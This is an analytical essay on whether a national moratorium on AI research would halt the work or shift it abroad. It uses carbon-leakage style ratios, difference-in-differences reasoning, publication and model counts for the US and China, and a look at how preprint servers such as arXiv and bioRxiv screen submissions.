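# Does a National Moratorium Stop AI Research or Move It Abroad?

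## What it means for research to move rather than stop

A research moratorium is a temporary or open-ended halt to a defined kind of research. A legislature can impose one by law, a funding agency can make one a condition of its grants, and scientists have sometimes agreed to one among themselves. When a single country halts, researchers elsewhere can continue, so the halt may reduce research in the field worldwide less than it does in that country. Governments have restricted enough areas of science over the past half century to give some evidence of how much less.

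In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* objected that a US moratorium would have no force abroad, where companies and governments would carry on. That is still the standard objection. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported it from opponents of a slowdown, who expect Chinese firms to pull ahead, and Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted the Speaker of the US House of Representatives to the same effect. As of December 2026, no country appears to have imposed a moratorium on AI research, so evidence about the effects of one has to come from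 other fields and from milder restrictions.

The objection combines two predictions. One is relocation, in which the same people or firms continue the work in another country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the whole line of argument, reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with little oversight, and industry testimony about a "brain drain" of founders. The other prediction is substitution, in which people already abroad do what the restricted researchers would have done. Brookings and the opponents in NPR's reporting have this in mind. A country can lose a line of work this way even if none of its scientists leave.

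### What governments restrict, and how researchers respond

A limit on funding leaves the work legal. In August 2001 President George W. Bush confined US federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells (cells from embryos that can become any type of cell in the body) to cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy did not limit private, state or local money. A ban on conduct makes the work illegal whoever pays for it. Louisiana, for example, banned the use or destruction of embryos for any purpose. In AI, a bill of September 2026, still a proposal, would pause development of systems that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department could review them, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026).

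Controls on publication are meant to limit the spread of results while laboratories keep running, though they also weaken the motive for the work, since scientists build careers on papers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments wanting to restrict AI research could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed and will tend to avoid work that falls outside accepted norms. Governments can also refuse visas to foreigners whom universities and companies would have hired.

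Restrictions on tools are usually meant to hold back work abroad. An export control, for example, requires government permission to pass goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The current case is US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan push in Congress to tighten them. The worry is that buyers will find another supplier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly predicts that if governments severely restrict access to AI models and offer no supervised alternative, demand will move to providers outside Western rules.

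Scientists under a restriction have options besides emigrating or giving up, and the stem-cell case has examples of most of them. They can turn to other funders. After 2001 Harvard raised private money, the biotechnology company Geron went on funding James Thomson, whose laboratory had first isolated the cells, and in 2004 California allocated $3 billion over ten years to the field, as *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* recounts. They can also collaborate with a laboratory in a country with looser rules, where the restricted step can be done.

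Researchers may also wait or do less, and if enough of them do, the work is in effect abandoned even if nobody announces it. State money was slow to arrive. New Jersey was the first state to administer funds for research projects, in December 2005, more than four years after the federal decision. Researchers who used private money but also held federal grants had to run a separate laboratory for the work that federal money could not support. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field.

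It can be hard to tell from outside whether research has stopped or moved. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), on why organisations drop AI systems, mentions "regulatory flight", in which organisations choose not to develop a technology in a region because its rules are stricter. An organisation that does this may have dropped the project or may be building it elsewhere, and the region's own statistics would be the same in both cases.

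### The leakage rate

One ratio puts these outcomes on a common scale:

L = (rise in research abroad caused by the restriction) ÷ (fall in research at home caused by the restriction)

The idea comes from climate policy, where economists worried that if some countries cut emissions, factories and their emissions would move to others. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. An International Energy Agency definition, quoted in CEESE's *Carbon leakage*, adds that both changes must result from the policy. This condition matters for research because most scientific fields are growing abroad anyway.

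Suppose a country is on course to publish 1,100 papers in some field in a given year. It restricts the field and publishes 700. The rest of the world was on course for 2,000 and publishes 2,100. The fall at home is 400 and the rise abroad is 100, so L = 100/400 = 0.25. A quarter of the lost work has reappeared elsewhere, and world output is 300 papers lower than it would have been. In general the world loses the fall at home multiplied by (1 − L). Holding the fall at home at 400 and varying only what happens abroad gives this:

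| Papers abroad (2,000 expected) | L | Change in world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | −0.25 | −500 |
| 2,000 | 0 | −400 |
| 2,100 | 0.25 | −300 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 1.25 | +100 |

At L = 0 the work stopped. At L = 1 all of it moved, so the restriction changed where the research happens but not how much of it there is. Above 1, the world does more of the research than if the country had left it alone. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the US stem-cell policy had this sort of effect, increasing funding and research worldwide. But the article attributes part of the increase to money from US state governments and donors, which would shrink the fall at home rather than raise output abroad.

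L can also be negative, because researchers abroad learn from the country that has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two AI rivals, a leader and a follower. The follower's capability grows through its own research and through diffusion, which is proportional to the gap between the two. If the leader halts, the gap narrows, diffusion shrinks, and the follower advances more slowly than it otherwise would have. The paper assumes this effect rather than measuring it. Its growth equation also has no term for researchers or firms that change countries, so a halt by the leader can only slow the follower in the model. In practice, a halt could both slow research abroad and move researchers or firms there, and L would be the net result.

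Climate estimates of leakage depend heavily on assumptions. One modelling study that the IPCC reviewed put leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, at 10.5%, with a range of 5–15%. Another produced rates from 25% to 130%, mainly because it assumed increasing returns to scale, strategic behaviour by firms, and products that are identical whichever country makes them. The IPCC thought real-world conditions made the high figures unlikely. The assumption about identical products suggests that research leakage should be high where any competent group could get the same result, and low where the work depends on the skill or equipment of a few laboratories. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, finds that estimated leakage is typically lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions.

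L does not distinguish relocation from substitution, since a hundred extra papers abroad count the same whether emigrants or locals wrote them. It can also mislead without the size of the fall at home. If private donors in the example had funded 300 of the 400 lost papers and output abroad had still risen by 100, L would be 1, which sounds like total failure, although most of the research would never have left home. L also depends on how joint papers with foreign partners are counted. Crediting them to both countries makes the fall at home look smaller, and the rise abroad larger, than giving each country half.

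### Estimating what would have happened

Two of the numbers in the example, the 700 papers at home and the 2,100 abroad, are easy to count. The 1,100 and the 2,000 are counterfactual, meaning the number of papers that would have been published without the restriction, and have to be estimated. The previous year's figure is a poor substitute for that estimate. If the country published 1,000 papers in the year before the restriction, a before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 300 and misses the 100 papers by which the field would have grown.

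The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted one. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) gives a famous example from labour economics. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared how fast-food employment changed there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania between February and November. They used Pennsylvania's change to estimate the change New Jersey would have seen without the rise.

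For research the comparison can be another field. These invented figures fit the example above:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, restricted field | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Home, similar unrestricted field | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| Abroad, restricted field | 1,900 | 2,100 | +200 |
| Abroad, similar unrestricted field | 1,900 | 2,000 | +100 |

The effect is −300 − 100 = −400 at home and 200 − 100 = +100 abroad. Dividing the rise by the fall gives L = 0.25 again, this time from numbers that someone could collect.

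The difference-in-differences method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the restriction both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) writes this as E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰), where Y⁰ is the outcome without the restriction, at time 0 or 1, and A is whether a group is subject to it. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe how the restricted field would have changed without the restriction. The method also requires that people did not act on the restriction before it took effect, for instance by rushing out papers.

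Furman and colleagues set three conditions for a control group in a study of science policy. The policy must not affect it, it must have resembled the restricted field beforehand, and its later course must plausibly show how the restricted field would have developed without the policy. For stem cells, they mainly used RNA interference, a life sciences breakthrough of the same period, which the policy did not affect. Even with a well-matched control, the estimated fall will be too large if scientists leave the restricted field for the control field, because the control then grows faster than it otherwise would have.

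The same field in other countries is a more tempting control because it faces the same scientific opportunities and no restriction. Using it is the main pitfall, because the comparison treats papers that the restriction added abroad as ordinary growth that home also missed. In the table, home changed by −300 and abroad by +200, so the comparison gives a fall of 500. The true fall is 400, because the restriction added 100 of the papers abroad. When both groups were on course to gain the same number of papers, as here, the method returns the true fall multiplied by (1 + L). A measured gap of 500 could then mean that 500 papers vanished and none moved, or that 250 papers moved abroad and the world lost nothing. The comparison cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot show whether research stopped or moved.

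Economists have found the same problem in other settings. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that the method subtracts any spillover onto the control group from the estimated effect, so a positive spillover lowers the estimate. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, give the example of competing suppliers. If some become more productive, their extra output lowers the price for everyone, so their revenue may fall even though it rises relative to their rivals'.

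This distortion is larger when the restricting country is large relative to the rest of the field. In percentage terms, which studies of science often use, the distortion in the example is mild. Output at home is 36% below the counterfactual, and a comparison with abroad gives 39%. Had all 400 papers moved, the comparison would give 47%. Butts's solution is to identify the units that the spillover reaches and stop using them as controls, which works if some units lie beyond its reach. In a science where everyone reads the same papers, few countries may be unaffected. That is a reason to prefer a different field as the control, and to be careful with results that give a country's output only relative to other countries, as the main stem-cell estimates of Furman and colleagues do.

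### How a machine-learning result becomes public

These estimates count papers or the citations between them, and papers are only one way machine-learning results reach other people. Authors often begin with a preprint, a paper released before, or without, peer review. They upload it to a free website called a preprint server, where moderators check it less thoroughly than a reviewer would. The main preprint server in this field is arXiv, which, according to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), lets authors decide whether to share code and data. Many authors also submit the paper to a conference, where reviewers decide whether to accept it. The big machine-learning conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading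 AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

Code may follow, and sometimes model weights, the trained parameters that let other people run a model without repeating the training. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe three common cases: no code, weights plus the code to run the model, or the training code as well. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied five conferences, which only partly overlap with those in Coakley's study, and found a marked drop in code sharing at all five in 2025. At two of them, sharing had been declining since 2023. Companies withhold code partly to make it harder for competitors to reproduce their work.

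How easily strangers can take up a piece of research, and so how much substitution to expect, depends partly on what its authors release. Edward Raff, whose results Hicsonmez and colleagues cite, tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at their official code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. With help from the original authors, the rate was 85%. A paper alone therefore transfers much of a result to another country, but not all of it. Researchers there would also need the computing power to train a large model again, unless its weights were released.

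If a government forbids publication and a company continues the research in private, the company's papers disappear from the national total just as they would if the company had closed the laboratory, so a count of papers cannot distinguish the two cases.

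## Where machine-learning research is done and published

A moratorium binds laboratories in the country that imposes it, so how much research it can halt depends on how much of the field is there. Researchers usually measure this share by sorting papers by the country of their authors' institutions. The authors' nationality does not matter, since a Chinese citizen working at a US university would come under US rules.

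The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications for 2024, up from roughly 102,000 for 2013. Chinese institutions account for 17.8% of the 2024 total, European ones for 11.1%, Indian ones for 7.6% and US ones for 7.3%. Papers with no known country are the largest category, at 39.3%.

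*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China's share of the world's AI papers at 35.9% in 2025, up from 4.9% in 2000, and the United States' share at 12.0%, down from 27.6%. A Chinese moratorium on AI research would cover either 18% or 36% of the world's AI papers, depending on which figure is used.

### Why the counts disagree

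Both sets of figures come from OpenAlex, a free online catalogue of scholarly papers, and most of the gap between them comes from how they treat papers with no known country. Stanford HAI includes these papers in its total. Hung took the data from OECD.ai, the AI statistics site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), where the shares cover only the roughly 51% of AI publications for which OpenAlex lists the authors' institutions. Removing the papers with no known country from Stanford HAI's figures raises the US share to 12.0% and the Chinese share to 29.2%, compared with Hung's shares of about 11.2% and 33.1% for the same year, 2024. The US figures then nearly agree, and the difference for China falls from 18 percentage points to four.

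This adjustment assumes that papers with no known country come from the same mix of countries as the rest. If they don't, the true US share could be anywhere from 7% to 47%, based on Stanford HAI's figures alone.

Many of these papers probably do name a country somewhere. arXiv's catalogue data does not include authors' institutions or countries, so *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) searched the papers themselves. It looked for a country first in email addresses, then in the lines above the abstract, then in the rest of the text, and found one for 92% of the papers. OpenAlex also has gaps and errors for journal papers. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that missing affiliations were a prominent reason why Scopus, a commercial database, credited institutions with papers that OpenAlex did not. *OpenAlex*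 (2025), a review of the database, reports that OpenAlex had 93% of the output of one French engineering school, the École des Ponts, but that 24% of the papers it listed under the school's name belonged to other institutions.

These gaps make leakage harder to measure because they change from year to year. Stanford HAI's "unknown" share jumped in 2024, which the institute attributes to changes in the catalogue's coverage. In the same year the US share of publications fell by 3 percentage points, from a little over 10%, while the US share of citations barely moved. Some of that fall is probably an artefact of the coverage changes. If Congress had passed a moratorium at the start of 2024, analysts could easily have attributed the whole drop to it.

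Differences in how joint papers are counted explain some of the remaining gap. Hung uses fractional counting, which splits the credit for a paper among its authors. If four authors are in the United States, one is in China and one is in France, the countries get 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, which gives each country one full credit. So does the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group whose figures Our World in Data republishes in *annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026). Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often co-author papers with researchers abroad. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* applies it to OpenAlex articles from 2025 and finds a Chinese share about twice the US share, compared with three times in Hung's figures. However, Poleg also uses a different OpenAlex label to identify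 AI papers.

Whole counting better estimates how many papers would involve someone subject to the moratorium. Fractional counting is closer to the amount of work the moratorium would remove, since foreign co-authors could often carry on without their partner. The two counts differ widely because the field is so international. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) reports that international collaborations made up nearly half of the papers in leading AI journals and conferences in 2020.

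Definitions of AI vary even more. Stanford HAI uses a program to match titles and abstracts to a list of computer science topics. Hung's figures include a paper only if OpenAlex tags it as artificial intelligence or machine learning, so a computer vision paper with neither tag is left out. Zhou and colleagues started from 41 conferences and 146 journals and found about 497,000 papers from 1990 to 2021. Another recent study, which used an OpenAlex subject label, found roughly four times as many for the same years. A Chinese white paper covered in Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) credits China with 273,900 AI publications in 2024, more than Stanford HAI finds in the whole world. It puts this at 29% of the global total, which implies some 940,000 AI papers worldwide. Its definition is obviously far wider, but its Chinese share is close to the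 29.2% from Stanford HAI's rescaled figures.

Language and database have smaller effects. Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications, which presumably lowers China's share, since some Chinese research appears only in Chinese. Dimensions, a database run by the company Digital Science, covers a different set of publications, and Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) took its headline from a report that used Dimensions. Hung's figures agree with that headline, with China at 35.9% and the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom at 27.2% combined. In Stanford HAI's figures, China is about level with the United States and Europe combined.

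China probably publishes about a third of all AI papers and the US about an eighth. China leads in every one of these counts, but nobody knows the percentages to within a few points.

### Journals, conferences and repositories

Stanford HAI's chart of publications by venue shows about 124,000 papers in journals in 2024, 62,500 in repositories such as arXiv and 62,000 at conferences. Journals account for a little under half, although the accompanying text puts their share at 62.8%, which does not match the chart. Some papers counted under repositories will change category once a journal or conference publishes them.

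Conferences account for a quarter of the papers but matter more than that share suggests, because the leading ones are selective. NeurIPS (2025), which has the highest attendance of the big AI conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. ICLR (2026), another of the top three in machine learning, accepted 5,355 of 19,525.

China now leads at NeurIPS. At ICLR it is either well ahead of the United States or about level with it, depending on the method. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, examined all papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists 12,046 entries for China, 9,058 for the United States, 1,120 for South Korea and 1,044 for the United Kingdom in its *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. The total is several times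 the number of papers, so the entries are presumably authors. Among the top eight countries, China has 46% of the entries and the United States 35%.

The gap looks wider at ICLR 2026, where Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 11,395 entries for China and 5,251 for the United States. But these totals are too low to include every author on the 19,809 submissions listed on the same page, and Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* warns that missing or ambiguous affiliations can leave a country blank.

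The best count for ICLR 2026 is by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy, who took affiliations from the accepted papers. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes three versions of his chart, which went viral in May. The popular version covers the 50 institutions with the most papers and gives each institution full credit for every paper it appears on. In that version, mainland China has about 44%, the United States 32%, Hong Kong 7.7% and Europe less than 10%. When Lopushanskyy split the credit for each paper among its institutions, mainland China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%. Tsinghua University in Beijing ranks first by first author, with 174 papers, and has at least one author on 332.

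A paper by three Chinese universities counts three times in the popular version and once in the split one, which may be why China's share drops so much. The split version better measures how much of the conference each country produced, but it still leaves some papers out. Sallan (2026), in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, notes that some authors gave an affiliation such as "Department of Computer Science", so many of these entries ended up under "Other".

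Sallan put the United States ahead of China at ICLR 2025 using data from Scopus. That partial sample can mislead, because Scopus had only 504 papers, while Paper Copilot lists 3,703 acceptances that year.

### Influence and capability

The United States does better on almost any measure that concentrates on the top of the field than on publication volume, which is a poor guide to influence. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, it produced 7.3% of publications but received 12.6% of citations, compared with 17.8% and 20.6% for China and 11.1% and 19.5% for Europe. Citation shares may somewhat overstate China's influence. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research*, which covers all sciences, found that Chinese research has the highest concentration of citations from within its own country.

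Hung found that China had recently also taken the largest share of the top quarter of AI papers, ranked by citations for their age. But of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China. The US lead was much bigger in 2021, at 64 to 33. A paper by authors in both countries counts for both, and recent rankings still shift as citations come in.

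The usual measure of capability is a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI chooses by hand, on grounds such as state-of-the-art performance or historical importance. Stanford HAI's report lists 95 for 2025, including 50 from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch AI keeps adding to the list, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web version of the same chapter, now gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, almost the same ratio as before.

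Model development is also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI released 19 of the 95 models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, for a total of 42. The 258,000 publications, by contrast, come from thousands of institutions.

### How countries' research is connected

How a halt in one country would affect others depends partly on how much they work together. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied this in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, using about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, again from OpenAlex, and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. They excluded articles whose location they could not establish.

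The study uses two networks of countries for each year. One links countries by the number of papers they wrote together, and the other by the number of times their papers cited each other. Raw counts are misleading because large countries have high counts with everybody. In 2021 France wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's.

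So Gallo and colleagues asked what each link would look like if countries chose partners at random. They generated 500 random networks for every year, which on average kept each country's number of partners and its total number of joint papers (or citations). They then calculated

z = (observed link − average link in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

A z above 2 means that two countries work together clearly more than their sizes would predict. Averaged over 2017 to 2021, the United States had links this strong with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or old allies such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China did not have such a link with each other. They wrote more joint papers and cited each other more every decade, but joint papers and citations both grew more slowly than the two countries' total output would predict, and the shortfall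 widened from 2000 to 2021.

The United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. Most of these results held when Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other kinds of random network, though a few countries, including Australia, changed groups.

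This can be true even though *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that China is the strongest collaborator of researchers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. China is now so large that it can be the biggest partner of all three and still collaborate with them less than its size would predict.

If the pattern has lasted, a US halt would probably do the most damage to research in countries such as the United Kingdom and Germany, which rely on US work more than their size explains, and less damage to research in China. A halt might slow research abroad by cutting off the flow of ideas, but that effect would then be weakest in China, the country that opponents of a US moratorium worry about most. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so collaboration may look quite different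 now.

### What publication counts miss

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one on their own. Among 2024 publications with a known affiliation, however, 68.1% came from academia and 11.5% from industry, although industry's share in the United States was about a quarter.

Companies also seem to be publishing fewer important papers. The number of industry papers in the annual top 100 fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with industry authors at the five conferences they studied has declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021, and they suggest that what companies still submit may be essentially academic research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar pattern in funding. Industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, but the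 share has since fallen by 14%. Citations to industry-funded papers have risen, so companies have lost little attention by publishing less.

In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. The most common release method, used for 45 of the 95 models, was an interface that lets customers query a model without getting a copy of it. The next most common was to publish the weights with no restrictions on their use. A competitor abroad can build on published weights even if the training methods stay secret.

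The most advanced work is therefore the least published, so paper counts understate research in the countries that do most of this work. Hung thinks this may explain part of the long US decline, because researchers have left universities for company laboratories, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, some of the apparent shift in research from the United States to China is a shift from public to private research within the United States.

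Unpublished company research is a serious problem for studies that measure leakage by counting papers. A moratorium that closed a company laboratory could stop a great deal of research while barely reducing the number of papers. If a rival company abroad took up the work in private, the count would miss that increase too. A leakage rate calculated from these two small changes would be a poor measure of how much of the important research had moved abroad.

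### How much a moratorium would cover

The figures below use Hung's fractional shares for papers, Lopushanskyy's split count for ICLR, and Stanford HAI's report for the rest.

| Measure | United States | China | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2025 | 12% | 36% | 48% |
| ICLR papers, 2026 | 28% | 28% | 56% |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2024 | 46% | 41% | up to 87% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% | up to 84% |

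The last two rows say "up to" because joint work can count for both countries.

A US moratorium would leave about seven-eighths of the world's AI papers untouched. Paper counts also give a rough idea of how hard the loss would be to replace. If a country with a share s of world output stops entirely, other countries have to raise their output by s ÷ (1 − s) to replace all of it (a leakage rate of 1). For US papers, that is a 14% rise. World output of AI papers grew by 6.3% in 2024, so the rest of the world would need about two extra years of growth at that pace. Replacing China's papers would take a rise of 56%, and replacing both countries' papers would take 92%.

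Replacing the notable models would be much harder. Without the United States, the other countries would have to produce 111% more than they do now, and without China, 46% more. If both stopped, the remaining countries would have to increase their output from about 15 models a year to 95. A joint moratorium could therefore leave half of the world's papers unaffected and still cover most frontier developers, whereas a US moratorium alone would not cover China, which produces the second-largest number of notable models.

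This arithmetic counts every paper equally, but other countries would replace research in some topics faster than in others. Zhou and colleagues found that countries tend to develop strengths in topics close to those they already have. In their data, which also end in 2021, the United States specialised in language processing and robotics, among other things, and China mostly in computer vision and classical statistical methods. Germany and the United Kingdom were also strong in language processing, and China's list of notable models suggests that it has since caught up in that field.

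The effect of a moratorium also depends on what it forbids. Few proposals would stop all AI research. About 34,000 of the 258,000 publications of 2024 were on generative AI, so a worldwide halt on that subject alone would not cover the other 87% of papers. A halt on training the largest models would directly affect a few dozen projects a year at a handful of companies, and would barely change the number of papers published. Whether those companies could continue in another country depends largely on where they could get the computing power.

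## How open preprint servers limit control over publication

A government that cannot close laboratories abroad might instead try to keep research results from reaching them. Those laboratories can take over the work fastest when people there can read what the restricted researchers had already found, and in machine learning they nearly always can. They usually find it on arXiv, a preprint server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991 at Los Alamos National Laboratory and that now holds more than three million papers.

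72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026) reports an estimate by the journal Nature that the most popular preprint servers will post over 900,000 papers in 2026, about twice as many as in 2022. The total includes duplicates because some authors post the same paper on several servers. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions, and found that the main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10%. They compared only abstracts, and only for preprints that a journal had accepted, so preprints as a whole may be less reliable. Even so, controls at the journal stage would come too late for most results.

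### A paper's route through arXiv

An author first registers with arXiv, giving a name, an email address and an institution. arXiv verifies the email address, and *Author Registration* warns against misrepresenting one's identity or employer. Anyone new to a subject area then needs an endorsement from an established author in that area. Endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the area between three months and five years earlier. They should know the newcomer or see the paper, and check that it suits the subject. arXiv does not expect them to read the paper in detail or decide whether it is correct.

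When uploading a paper, the author grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute it and promises in the same agreement that the work contains nothing defamatory, obscene or otherwise unlawful.

Before arXiv posts a paper, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the field check that it reads like scholarship, fits a subject arXiv covers, contains some original research and isn't plagiarized. Software helps them by comparing the paper's text with other arXiv papers. Moderators can move a paper to a different category or decline it, and authors can appeal, but moderators don't give feedback on the science.

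A paper can appear on arXiv less than a day after it is submitted. Under the *Submission Guidelines*, papers that arrive by 14:00 New York time generally appear at 20:00. arXiv has about 30 staff. In October 2026 it received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), or about 1,900 per working day.

Once arXiv has announced a paper, the author cannot take it back. *Withdrawing an article* explains that a withdrawal adds a new version with a public notice and no download link, while the earlier versions stay online in full. arXiv considers requests for complete removal only from submitters who had no legal right to license the paper, but it reserves the power to remove work to comply with the law.

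arXiv's public rules do not include a check for danger at any of these steps. Its published grounds for declining a paper include poor language, thin content and offensive images, but not dual-use content, meaning work that people could use for harmful as well as useful ends. The closest requirement is the author's own promise that the work is lawful. Moderators could still turn away a paper that alarmed them, because the list of grounds is not exhaustive and arXiv can decline any paper.

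### Screening at the biology servers

bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, screen papers before posting them. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) reports that medRxiv screens for material that could endanger patients or the public, which may include dual-use studies. When medRxiv opened in 2019, a co-founder expected that it would "almost certainly not post" studies of pathogens that could cause harm, and it has declined work on pathogens with pandemic potential. It made an exception for the virus that causes COVID-19 so that knowledge about new variants could spread quickly. bioRxiv does basic screening for health and biosecurity risks. Many servers don't screen at all. In one analysis that Smith and Sandbrink cite, 68% checked papers in some way before posting them.

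During the pandemic, the two servers also refused all papers that predicted a COVID-19 therapy from computation alone, according to *The Story behind the Science*, an insiders' history of the servers. They were receiving computational studies predicting that some alternative medicine would treat the disease, and their managers worried about runs on ordinary drugs. This is the closest precedent for refusing a class of AI papers, but the servers chose the rule themselves, most scientists approved of it, and a screener could usually apply it from the abstract.

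Nobody knows how much hazardous work gets through preprint servers' screening. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from US and international control lists, and found 2,361 matches. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent matches on 17 criteria, such as whether the work extends the range of hosts a virus can infect, and it flagged 232. If those 1,000 were typical of the matches, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged. Posting the flagged preprints was not necessarily a failure of screening, because much of the work serves public health and Sharma and colleagues did no large-scale check of the flags against human judgement.

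They also scored 500 random arXiv papers as a control. These averaged 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.16 for the bioRxiv papers that had matched a search term. A hazard screen written for pathogens would therefore find almost nothing on arXiv, which would need different warning signs to catch any dangerous AI papers.

arXiv grew up in physics, where the question rarely came up. Ginsparg's view, as 72news.ru reports it, is that if somebody has a mad theory of cosmology and it gets out, no lasting harm follows. That is less obviously true of a paper on breaking a cipher.

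Journals offer little more protection. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, only a minority of life science journals have written policies on dual-use risks, and in the best-known disputes, including those over altered flu viruses, editors and advisers eventually decided to publish.

### Why arXiv tightened its rules in 2025 and 2026

arXiv has become stricter since late 2025 because it has too many papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its latest limit, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The last of these months also brought almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris names AI tools as one cause. The section of arXiv devoted to AI has grown more than sixfold in two years, according to The Insider (2026).

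arXiv began tightening its rules with surveys of existing research and position papers, which argue for a view. *Attention Authors* (October 2025) announced that the computer science section would consider these only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. arXiv explained that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write" (quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*).

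arXiv's next change affected first-time authors, who until January 2026 needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January they have needed the backing of an established author in the same field, a rule meant to stem fraudulent submissions (Jones, 2026). In February arXiv began to require a full English text, where an English abstract had previously been enough. Volunteer moderators cannot judge papers in languages they do not read. About 1% of submissions are not in English, according to Physics Today. Slator covers the change from the translation industry's side.

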